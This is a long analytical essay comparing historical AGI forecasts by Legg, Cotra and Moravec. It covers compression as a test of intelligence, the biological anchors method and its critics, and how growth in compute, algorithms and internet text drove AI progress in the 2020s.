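Suppose a monkey hears a tone and then gets juice worth 1. At first the tone has a value of 0 to the monkey, so the juice produces a surprise of 1, and the monkey raises its estimate of the tone's value. After many repetitions the estimate reaches 1, and the juice produces a surprise of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz found that certain cells in monkeys' brains that release dopamine fire in roughly this pattern. Peter Dayan, Legg's supervisor at the Gatsby Unit, had helped to explain the finding.

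Many people had told Legg that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI. He replied in the comments that the brain uses it, which was a good hint that it could be an important part of a workable design. He thought that as such hints accumulated, the range of designs that might contain a working one shrank exponentially.

Legg called the cortex "the really tough nut to crack". He expected neuroscientists who studied it to be of little use to AGI for five years, and probably longer. He looked to machine learning for a substitute, and guessed that within ten years deep belief networks and several related methods would produce layered models of events over time that could essentially fill the cortex's role.

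Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues introduced deep belief networks in 2006. A deep belief network learns one layer at a time and needs no labels. The first layer learns patterns in the raw data, such as strokes in images of handwritten digits. The next layer learns patterns among the strokes, such as loops, and so on. Running the finished network from top to bottom produces new images of digits, so researchers call it a generative model. By about 2012, researchers had found that they could train all the layers at once with enough examples and graphics cards, and deep belief networks went out of use.

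None of the methods Legg named became the substitute, but his description of what they would produce fits large language models well. They have many layers, learn without labels, and generate sequences one piece at a time. OpenAI's GPT-2, the first such model to write passable paragraphs, came out in February 2019, within his ten years. It handled only text, whereas the cortex also deals with sight, sound and movement. From about 2024 companies added reinforcement learning to such models, which was the other half of his plan.

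Legg's forecast matched the route AI actually took more closely than any other forecast made before 2010. Kurzweil's forecast depended on scientists understanding the cortex, while Legg expected engineers to succeed without that understanding.

### The proto-AGI of 2019

At the end of 2011, Legg added a forecast that people could check sooner. He expected "an impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, by which he meant a system with basic vision, hearing, movement control and language that could also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. The system would learn nearly all of its vision, hearing, movement control and language.

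By the end of 2019 researchers had all the components, but in separate systems. Networks recognised images and speech better than most people had expected in 2011. A robot hand from OpenAI had learned in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, and GPT-2 could write. A DeepMind project from 2017 came closest to combining these abilities. Its simulated agent learned to see, move about a room and follow short written instructions, including new combinations of words, but it could not hear and its language was very limited.

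DeepMind's Gato, announced in May 2022, came much closer. A single network with about 1.2 billion weights played Atari games, described pictures, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. It could not process sound, and it was mediocre at most of these tasks. Legg's forecast was therefore wrong as worded, and two to four years early even if read loosely. Some readers of his old post thought a laboratory could have built such a system by 2019 with a serious effort, which is plausible, but forecasters have to predict what people will try. As late as October 2023, Legg told Patel that the next big landmark would be multimodality, the combination of text with images, sound and other data.

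In the 2011 interview, he also named a warning sign that AGI was within five years: a machine that learned a very wide range of games from what it saw and applied its understanding of one game to others. DeepMind's first famous system, published in 2015, learned 49 Atari games from the screen, but it used a separate network for each. Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 fit Legg's description much better. If they count, his sign appeared in 2026, which suggests AGI by about 2031.

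### Compression as a test of intelligence

Legg's interest in generative models and rewards also had a theoretical source. He wrote his doctorate under Marcus Hutter, who had described an ideal agent called AIXI. It considers every computer program that could have produced what it has seen so far, gives shorter programs more weight, uses them to predict what each action would lead to, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider. In 2007 Legg and Hutter used the same ideas to define intelligence:

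intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the reward an agent earns in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program describing that environment. An environment with a K of 10 counts 1,024 times as much as one with a K of 20. An agent scores well if it earns rewards in many environments, especially simple ones.

According to this theory, a mind needs excellent prediction and a way to use it to get rewards. Language models trained first on text and then with reinforcement learning have both. But the theory assumes unlimited computing power, so it didn't help Legg estimate when AGI would arrive.

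Hutter turned the part about prediction into a contest. In August 2006 he launched the Hutter Prize, with a fund of €50,000 for people who could compress a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia into less space than the existing record of about 18 megabytes. He regarded this as a test of intelligence because compression depends on prediction. A good code spends few bits on what it expects:

bits needed = −log₂(probability given to what comes next)

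Suppose a program predicts the word after "Paris is the capital of" and gives "France" a probability of one half. Storing that word takes one bit. A program with no geographical data might give it a probability of 1 in 1,024, and the word then needs ten bits. To unpack the file, the computer runs the same program on the words already recovered, gets the same predictions, and uses the stored bits to choose the next word. A program whose predictions draw on more information about the world therefore produces a smaller file.

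A language model's training reduces nearly the same quantity. The loss for each word is −ln(probability), which is the number of bits multiplied by a constant, and is also a forecaster's log score with the sign reversed. So a model with a lower loss on a text could compress that text further. Perplexity is another way to express the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress.

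Hutter had picked almost the right target 14 years before GPT-3, but his rules kept contestants from reaching it by scale. The program had to run in about ten hours on an ordinary PC with one gigabyte of memory. At a generous 4 billion operations a second, that allows about 1.4×10¹⁴ operations. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3×10²³, about two billion times as many. Contestants could not avoid this limit by training a network beforehand on a bigger machine, because the size of the program counted towards the total. GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes, 3,500 times as much as the text.

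These rules suited a contest that rewarded clever ideas over expensive hardware. The winners used small neural networks to blend the predictions of many simple models, but the record fell by only about a sixth between 2006 and 2017. A researcher who followed the prize closely would therefore have had little reason to expect ChatGPT.

In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind, including Hutter, tested the connection on a large model in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, against about 32% for the common program gzip. This was partly memory, because Chinchilla had trained on Wikipedia. More surprisingly, it also did well on data unlike its training text, compressing patches of photographs to 43.4% and recorded speech to 16.4%. That beat PNG and FLAC, which are designed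 for images and sound respectively. But the Hutter Prize also counts the size of the weights, which brought Chinchilla's Wikipedia file to about 140 times the original, so it could not have won.

### Where 2025 came from

The essayist Gwern wrote in 2023 that everyone except Legg had been wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning. He recalled that neural networks were unimpressive in 2008, when a leading laboratory had achieved little more than winning contests on handwritten digits. Even people who believed that networks must eventually work, because brains do, thought success was a very long way off. "Everyone" is too strong, since Hinton and a few others had staked their careers on networks, but they did not publish dates for AGI.

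Gwern also thought that Legg had been right partly for the wrong reasons. In his account, half of Legg's confidence came from the growth of computing and half from excitement about neuroscience, which was supposed to supply modules that DeepMind could fit together. His example of the result was Agent57, a 2020 system that beat a human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set. Most of DeepMind's research in this style has since gone out of fashion, and the transformer's design draws even less on the brain than earlier networks did. DeepMind, which Legg co-founded in 2010, also fell behind OpenAI in scaling language models.

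This criticism is fair about what Legg believed in 2009, except that he had already concluded that studying the cortex would not help in the near future. It does less to undermine his date of 2025. By then he had been giving that date for about ten years, since before he worked on neuroscience and before deep belief networks existed, so neither can have produced it, though both made him more confident in it.

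Legg had assumed from the start that computing power and data would grow, and both did. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion word fragments, roughly a thousand times as much language as a person hears by the age of 20. According to IT之家, Legg told Patel that training on more than a human lifetime of data was the first step towards unlocking AGI. He had also assumed that researchers would find suitable algorithms by the time enough computing power was available. He had little evidence for that in 2001 and somewhat more in 2009.

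It is unclear how he got from these premises to 2025. Critics can redo Moravec's calculation with better numbers, but Legg's 2009 post contains no step that converts an amount of computing or data into a year, so nobody can say what his forecast should have been if he had known how much computation training would take. The hardware came about one doubling later than he expected, which hardly matters to a forecast with most of its probability spread over two decades.

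## Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors forecast

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra published a calculation of how much computation it would take to train an AGI, something Shane Legg never did. Her median date was about 25 years later than his most likely year. Her employer, Open Philanthropy, had asked her when human-level AI would arrive. The answer mattered because Open Philanthropy probably controlled most of the money in AI safety, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

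Unlike Moravec and Kurzweil, Cotra seems to have been more accurate about how AI would be built than about when. She assumed that a company would train one enormous neural network, which is how AI has been developed since. Her median of about 2050 now looks late to many forecasters, though not to the panel that gave the same year in 2026.

According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra's exact question was in which year an AI project might be able to afford the computation needed to train a "transformative model". Copies of this model would raise economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. That is a much more demanding standard than most definitions of AGI.

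### From a brain to a training run

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated that the brain runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, ten times Moravec's figure. She expected engineers' designs to be less efficient than the brain, so she gave her model ten times the brain's figure, 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Neural networks do a fairly constant amount of arithmetic per parameter, so she estimated that the model would have about 3×10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

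She then estimated how much training such a network would need:

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

A "second" is the amount of data a person takes in during one second. The number of examples rises with the size of the network, and Cotra estimated it as 1,700 × parameters^0.8. The number of seconds per example is the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. The horizon is very short for predicting the next word, because the guess can be checked immediately, but it might be a year for running a company.

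Cotra tried the formula on a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, trained to learn unfamiliar video games as fast as a person does. She assumed 3×10⁹ parameters, 10¹¹ FLOP per second, and an hour of play per example:

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3×10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2×10²⁵ FLOP

That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it. GPT-4 probably took about as much computation.

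The horizon length was her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution had developed that ability over generations lasting months or years, so each training example might have to be that long. But she saw ways to shorten the examples. Human raters could reward actions that usually lead to good results later, for instance, and a network that had learned short steps of reasoning could combine them. She therefore gave the neural network three possible horizons and added three estimates based on other biological comparisons, calling all six "anchors".

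| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to the age of 32, plus an allowance for less efficient learning | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Examples of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and examples lasting years | 3×10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Examples of about 9 hours | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
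| Long horizon | Examples of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²¹ animals alive at a time and 10⁴ FLOP per second for each animal. The typical animal is a nematode, a tiny worm. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because companies could already afford training runs not far below it, and she thought one of them would have built a transformative model if so little computation were enough. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low, in which case she assumed no transformative AI this century.

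The medians differ by a factor of ten trillion. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that the full distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and expresses doubt that the report should make anyone much less uncertain.

### From a training run to a year

Three trends close the gap between these requirements and what a company can afford. In Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that:

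- better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years
- the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until it is a million times cheaper
- spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP

If algorithms also take 2.5 years per halving, effective computation (raw computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grows after 2025 by

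1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5 times a year

Cotra combined these trends with the weighted anchors and got an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) changed her forecast from a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050 to a 35% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2040. The main reason was that she now required less of the AI. She had been imagining a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science, but now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon develop the remaining capabilities. For example, if people would need ten years to develop an AI scientist, automated researchers that made the work go ten times faster would cut that to one year.

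She had also come to think that the first such models would not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short horizons more plausible. She did not list faster algorithmic progress among her main reasons. In the comments under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, a reader asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic progress halved compute requirements every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested they halved every year.

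### Alexander's verdict in 2026

Scott Alexander returned to the forecast in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He credits Cotra with being right about several premises that critics had doubted. More computation kept improving AI, companies built the giant data centres, and effective computation remained a useful measure of progress. He blames the forecast's late date mainly on her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%.

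Cotra warned readers that she had done "very little research" on this number. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who took six image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019 and retrained each until it matched AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means the computation required had halved every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers could work directly on improving image recognition, while nobody could yet test their ideas on a transformative model.

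According to Alexander, later research showed that the rate depends heavily on the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and few improvements were left to find. Algorithms for the most advanced models improved much faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three recent estimates of the halving time for language models, ranging from six to eight months.

Alexander relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who found that effective computation had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. Crox was reviewing Tom Davidson's later version of the forecast, which allows for AI speeding up its own development and has a median of 2043. With the measured growth rates, it gives 2030. This does not quite test Cotra's own model, which leaves out that speedup.

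### How far one number moves the date

A simpler calculation isolates the effect. GPT-3 took about 3×10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 3×10³⁴, a hundred billion times as much. The waiting time is

years = log(10¹¹) ÷ log(yearly growth)

With growth of 2.5 times a year, this is 28 years, which gives 2048, close to Cotra's median. The table shows the same calculation for the three neural-network anchors at several growth rates.

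| Growth in effective computation | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's rates after 2025 (2.5 times a year) | 2039 | 2048 | 2057 |
| Algorithms at Hernandez and Brown's rate (3.1 times) | 2035 | 2042 | 2049 |
| Algorithms at the measured rate (5.6 times) | 2030 | 2035 | 2039 |
| Raw computation at the measured rate (4.8 times) | 2031 | 2036 | 2041 |
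| Both at the measured rates (10.7 times) | 2027 | 2031 | 2034 |

The calculation leaves out the faster spending growth Cotra expected before 2025, which would make the dates earlier, and the limits she placed on the trends, which would make some of the dates later.

Correcting only Cotra's estimate for algorithmic progress moves the medium-horizon date from 2048 to 2035, so Alexander is right that this one number makes the forecast much less accurate. But correcting only her estimate for raw computation moves it to 2036. Alexander judges her assumptions about spending and prices to be close to what happened, which is reasonable for the years up to 2025. After that, she expected raw computation to grow 1.9 times a year. If it keeps growing 3.6 times a year, as it has recently, her caution about future spending will have shifted her forecast almost as much as her estimate for algorithmic progress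 did.

The choice of anchor also matters, and Alexander is too generous about it. He thinks the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but nobody knows yet how much computation transformative AI needs. If effective computation has grown 10.7 times a year since GPT-3, by 2026 it had reached the equivalent of about 4.5×10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. If that was enough, the medium-horizon anchor was nearly 70,000 times too high. At the same growth rate, the short-horizon anchor will be about right if transformative AI arrives in 2027, and the medium-horizon anchor will be about right if it arrives in 2031.

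Alexander also uses METR's results to rule out the short horizon, since models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This confuses the length of task that a finished model can complete, which METR measures, with the length of a training example, which is Cotra's horizon. When Alexander wrote, models that had learned mostly by predicting the next word could already complete tasks that take people several hours, which suggests that short examples can teach a lot. Reinforcement learning on longer tasks has also helped, so the evidence doesn't settle which horizon is right.

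Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had also noticed by 2022 that Cotra gave a wide range for the computation needed but used single values for price trends and algorithmic progress. With the medium-horizon anchor alone, a range of rates of algorithmic progress from hers to the measured one would have covered dates from 2035 to 2048. Leaving out this uncertainty made early dates look less likely than she had reason to think they were.

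### Objections to the method

One critic replied that Alexander's partial defence missed the real fault. Rough estimates with many steps work when each step is roughly right. Multiplying five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, typically gives an error of only a factor of about 4.7. But if one step is pure guesswork, so is the final answer. The critic thought the nematodes showed that Cotra's method was detached from reality, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2021.

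Alexander argues that the highest and lowest anchors cancel, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor hardly changes the forecast. The critic replied that a method that produces absurd extremes gives no reason to trust the middle. This objection is too harsh on the evolution anchor, which Cotra weighted at only 10% and thought probably overestimated the computation needed. It is a better objection to the medium-horizon anchor, which depends on estimates of the brain's speed, the efficiency of engineers and the length of a training example. Cotra could have been wrong about any of these by a factor of ten or more.

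However, errors in estimating the computation needed matter less when growth is fast. A thousandfold error moves the date by nearly eight years at Cotra's growth rates, but by only three years if growth is 10.7 times a year. Moravec's method had the same advantage.

The critic also cited AI models that since 2024 have used extra computation while answering, and counted this as the kind of new method Yudkowsky had expected to overtake the forecast. Alexander considers the change too small to explain Cotra's error. It did improve AI in a way Cotra could not have predicted with her model, which counts only training. But it still means running large neural networks for longer, so it hardly refutes her choice of such networks as the route to AGI.

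David Schneider-Joseph raised a more specific objection in a comment that Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated how far engineers lag behind nature by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys, and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons have little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so the starting year is partly arbitrary. If she had applied the same estimate to the algorithms of 2000, the requirement would have halved every 2.5 years and fallen 256-fold by 2020. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

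### Did social pressure choose the date?

A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that Cotra's conclusion was "more or less already written by social pressures and vibes". If she had got algorithmic progress right, the reader argued, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. The reader was accusing her only of the motivated thinking that most people do, not of deceit. As evidence, the reader noted that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she had attributed it mostly to thinking and conversation rather than to events.

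Alexander replied that looking into the forecast had made him believe this less. He said Cotra had used the only suitable study of algorithmic progress at the time, so she had little freedom to choose another number, and he thought nearly everything else was right. He added that the date would still have been much too late if she had rounded the study's rate up. The table supports this last point, since the study's own rate still gives 2042 with the medium horizon.

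The reader answered that Cotra's revision listed about five changes that brought the date forward, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress, so she had plenty of freedom elsewhere in the model. This is correct. At Cotra's own growth rates, moving from the long to the short horizon changes the date by 18 years, and she considered all these horizons plausible. One forecaster recalls putting his own numbers into her spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. But her freedom to choose another date isn't evidence that pressure made her choose this one. The reader also acknowledged that her revision came before the release of ChatGPT, which is when opinion changed most.

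### A better model with a worse date

Holden Karnofsky offered a different defence in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date. Training one giant network by brute force is an expensive way to build AI, so the year it becomes affordable is a rough latest date, and a cheaper method could bring AI sooner. On this reading, an early arrival would not refute the method, but it would count against Cotra's probabilities, because she gave only 8% to the years before 2030.

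Cotra gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, so if it does, her log score will be ln 0.08 = −2.53. Someone who gave the same period 36%, the share of people who habitually name such a date, would score −1.02. Cotra could still score higher on date and route together, but even if she is credited with having given that route 100%, the other person must have given scaled neural networks less than a 22% chance (0.08 ÷ 0.36). She also finished her report a month after GPT-3 came out, so choosing this route took much less foresight than it would have in 1998.

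Moravec's much cruder method gave the 2020s because his two errors, about training and spending, nearly cancelled. This was luck, since he had no reason to expect them to be the same size. Cotra corrected both, but she still underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve and spending would grow. Both of these errors made her date later, so they added up.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because Moravec predicted only the hardware for the 2020s. He expected the machine itself in about 2040, ten years before Cotra's original median and the same year as her revised one. He also required the machine to match people's physical abilities, which Cotra did not.

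Judging the forecasts only by their dates would favour Moravec partly for his luck, but judging them only by their models would let a detailed report excuse a wrong date. Cotra deserves credit for setting out her calculation so clearly that other people could find the faulty number, replace it and see how the result changed. That credit should be limited until a corrected version predicts something surprising. The correction to 2030 has not yet done so, because it came in 2025, when many forecasters already expected a date near that.

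Which forecast proves closer depends on when such AI arrives. If it comes around 2030, Cotra's original median will be 20 years late and Moravec's hardware date nearly right. If it comes around 2040, his date for the machine itself and her revised forecast will both look very accurate. If it comes in 2050, her original median will be correct, even though algorithms improved much faster in the early 2020s than she assumed. Either progress must then have slowed sharply, or the task must have needed far more computation than she thought. In both cases she will have been right, like Moravec, because her errors cancelled.

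## How much of the 2020s progress compute explains

Moravec and Kurzweil based their forecast dates on curves of computing power, and Legg based his partly on one. Their reasoning deserves credit only if computing power was a main cause of the progress of the 2020s, and it deserves less credit if computing power grew for reasons that their curves left out.

### What a scaling law measures

To find a scaling law, researchers train a family of similar networks, each with more computation than the last. They record the loss that each network reaches on text it has not seen, and fit a curve to the results. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known curves for language models in 2020. The version for the GPT-3 family is

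loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the training computation in units of about 8.6×10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3 used about 3,640 units, which gives a loss of 1.73. Each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 10%, so a thousand times GPT-3's computation would lower it to 1.24. Perplexity, the equivalent number of equally likely choices, would fall from 5.6 to 3.5.

The formula predicts loss but not what a model can do. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which surprised most people. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay begun in 2020, Gwern writes that he knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively that this ability would emerge at the scale it did.

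Gwern also explains why a small fall in loss can matter a lot. A model that knows nothing needs 8 bits to encode each character of text. Learning which letters are common cuts this to about 5 bits, and sentences start to make sense at about 2. After that, each gain is tiny. For example, a model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" saves less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses. People manage about 0.7 bits, and Gwern thinks that much of the remaining gap consists of common sense and reasoning. This is plausible, but nobody knows what loss would amount to AGI, so forecasters could not have predicted its date even with a perfect scaling law.

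### The case for computation

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He gave the falling cost of computation as the main reason. Researchers usually work as if their computing power will stay the same, so they improve their programs by building in their own knowledge. This helps for a while, but general methods overtake these programs once much more computing power is available.

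A computer-vision researcher quoted on the blog New Savanna spent months at Oxford designing specialised networks. In early 2021, a simple system trained with far more computation outperformed them. The researcher then found that Moravec had made much the same case for computing power in his 1976 essay "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence".

Sutton was comparing methods and did not claim that computation was enough by itself. Gwern describes a stronger view, the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once people have a network design that keeps improving with size, they can get ever more sophisticated behaviour by training larger versions on more data. He contrasts this with the "weak" version he attributes to DeepMind, in which researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one by one, using computing power to search for them. If the strong version is right, a forecaster can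 rely mostly on a hardware curve, whereas under the weak version the date of AGI also depends on a series of inventions.

### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

The computation used to train the largest models has grown 4.8 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Three things can increase it:

training compute = speed per dollar of hardware × dollars of hardware × length of the run

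*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an Epoch estimate that computing speed per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Dividing the yearly growth in training compute, a factor of 4.8, by both leaves a factor of about 2.6 for spending on hardware. The table compounds these rates over five years, and its last column uses logarithms because the factors multiply.

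| Source of growth | Per year | Over five years | Share of growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.3 times | 3.7 times | 17% |
| More spending on hardware | 2.6 times | 130 times | 62% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 times | 5.4 times | 21% |
| Total | 4.8 times | 2,500 times | 100% |

In a different breakdown, which starts in 2018, Epoch AI estimates that each year chips became 1.41 times as fast, companies used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. By these estimates, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute. The breakdown doesn't separate price from spending, because a faster chip may also cost more.

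Moravec and Kurzweil extended only the first row of the table. Over five years, Moravec's doubling every 18 months would have given a factor of 10 and Kurzweil's yearly doubling a factor of 32, both far short of the actual factor of 2,500. If companies had kept their budgets and training times at 2020 levels, hardware improving by a factor of 1.3 a year would not have supplied the computation of 2025 until about 2050. At Moravec's rate, hardware would have reached that level in 2037.

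The best defence of the hardware forecasters is that cheap computing caused the spending. The two graphics cards that trained the ImageNet winner in 2012 cost about $1,000 and could together do about 3 trillion operations a second. In 1998, $1,000 bought about 100 million operations a second, so the same speed would have cost about $30 million. No company would have spent billions on neural networks without cheap experiments to show that they worked. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* similarly suggests that developers saw that deep learning improved with scale and quickly built larger clusters, though Epoch is not confident in this explanation. On this account, cheaper hardware started the boom, but larger budgets, which Moravec's $1,000 rule left out, determined how far it went in the 2020s.

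Training compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer, but this source of growth may soon run out. Epoch estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that the largest will reach this limit around 2027. Companies would then have to buy chips even faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

### How fast algorithms improved

Algorithmic progress, which Cotra set too low, is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimated a 44-fold algorithmic gain in image recognition over seven years, compared with an 11-fold gain from hardware. But *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that choosing an easier or harder target result could change the estimated pace about tenfold.

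The usual estimate for language models is a threefold algorithmic improvement per year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to 230 systems. The estimate wrongly assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the rate up to nine times slower.

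In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get round another problem, which is that most tests become too easy within a few years. They put models and tests on one scale:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 100%, so a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that took different tests can be compared through models that took both. The team used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Its main estimate of algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, with a range from twofold to 50-fold depending on the family of models. Another statistical method gives 20-fold a year.

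Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), got higher figures for 2023 to 2025. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he tracked the least computation any model had needed to reach each of a series of capability levels. That amount fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and by a weighted average of about 60. The factors for single levels ranged from 2 to 30,000, which one reader took as a sign that the method was unreliable. Scher agreed that the exact number was uncertain. His overall guess is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

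The difference arises partly because Scher measured how fast other developers catch up with an existing capability. They can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with only 3% of the computation. But somebody had to train the larger model first, so catch-up rates probably overstate how much algorithms help the most advanced models. Scher also counts gains from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which the three-times figure leaves out. Even estimates that agree may not confirm one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that some measure training efficiency and others the efficiency of running a finished model.

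Anson Ho, first author on the studies behind the three-times and six-times figures, reviews the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His personal best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. The table combines three of the estimates with the 4.8-fold growth in computation.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Share from better algorithms and data | Share from more computation | Part due to cheaper hardware |
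| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 41% | 59% | 10% |
| 6 times | 53% | 47% | 8% |
| 10 times | 59% | 41% | 7% |

More compute explains roughly half of the growth in effective compute since 2020, and cheaper hardware explains a tenth or less of it. Both figures rest on the assumption that algorithms and compute are separate causes, which may be wrong.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

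Ho's best guess of 10 times a year implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. Yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for improvements that could explain the gain by removing modern features from a small transformer and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most features reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together reduced it by a factor of 7.9 relative to an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7.

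The team then trained both kinds of network at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. The transformer's advantage grew with scale because its loss fell faster as computation increased.

Extending the curves to the computation typical of notable models in 2023 gives these gains over the LSTM:

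352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Switching to transformers accounts for the factor of 352, a better balance between network size and the amount of training text accounts for the factor of 3.7, and everything else accounts for the factor of 2.6. The first two gains depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total when measured in logarithms.

If this is right, much of what researchers counted as a steady flow of new algorithms was one good algorithm run on ever larger computers. Gundlach and colleagues show that the usual measure can mislead because its result depends on the baseline. A series of growing transformers with one later improvement appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but shows no yearly gain when compared with a plain transformer.

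These results make computation more important than the table of shares suggests, because most of the algorithmic gains would have been much smaller without it. But computation doesn't deserve sole credit for those gains, since they also required the invention of the transformer. The 2023 figure also relies on a very long extrapolation, from LSTM experiments that stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP to about 10²² FLOP. A small error in the slope of either curve would change the 352 figure a great deal.

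### Text from the internet

A network trained with more computation also needs more text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the number of weights and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, with about 20 word fragments per weight. Training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment, so a given amount of text can make good use of only so much computation:

useful computation ≈ 6 × (fragments ÷ 20) × fragments

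The British National Corpus, one of the largest collections of English available to researchers in the 1990s, has 100 million words, or perhaps 130 million fragments. By this formula, that is enough text for about 5×10¹⁵ operations of training. Moravec's $1,000 machine, at 10¹⁴ operations per second, would finish in under a minute. Going through the text four times would take about a quarter of an hour. After that, a faster computer would have helped very little.

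Moravec's and Kurzweil's curves did not include this limit on data. The internet removed it by giving researchers trillions of words that people had typed for other reasons. A determined laboratory could instead have scanned a library of ten million books, which also holds about a trillion words, but that would have been slow and expensive. The internet therefore made large language models much easier to build, but they would have been possible without it. Legg deserves some credit for assuming that data would grow.

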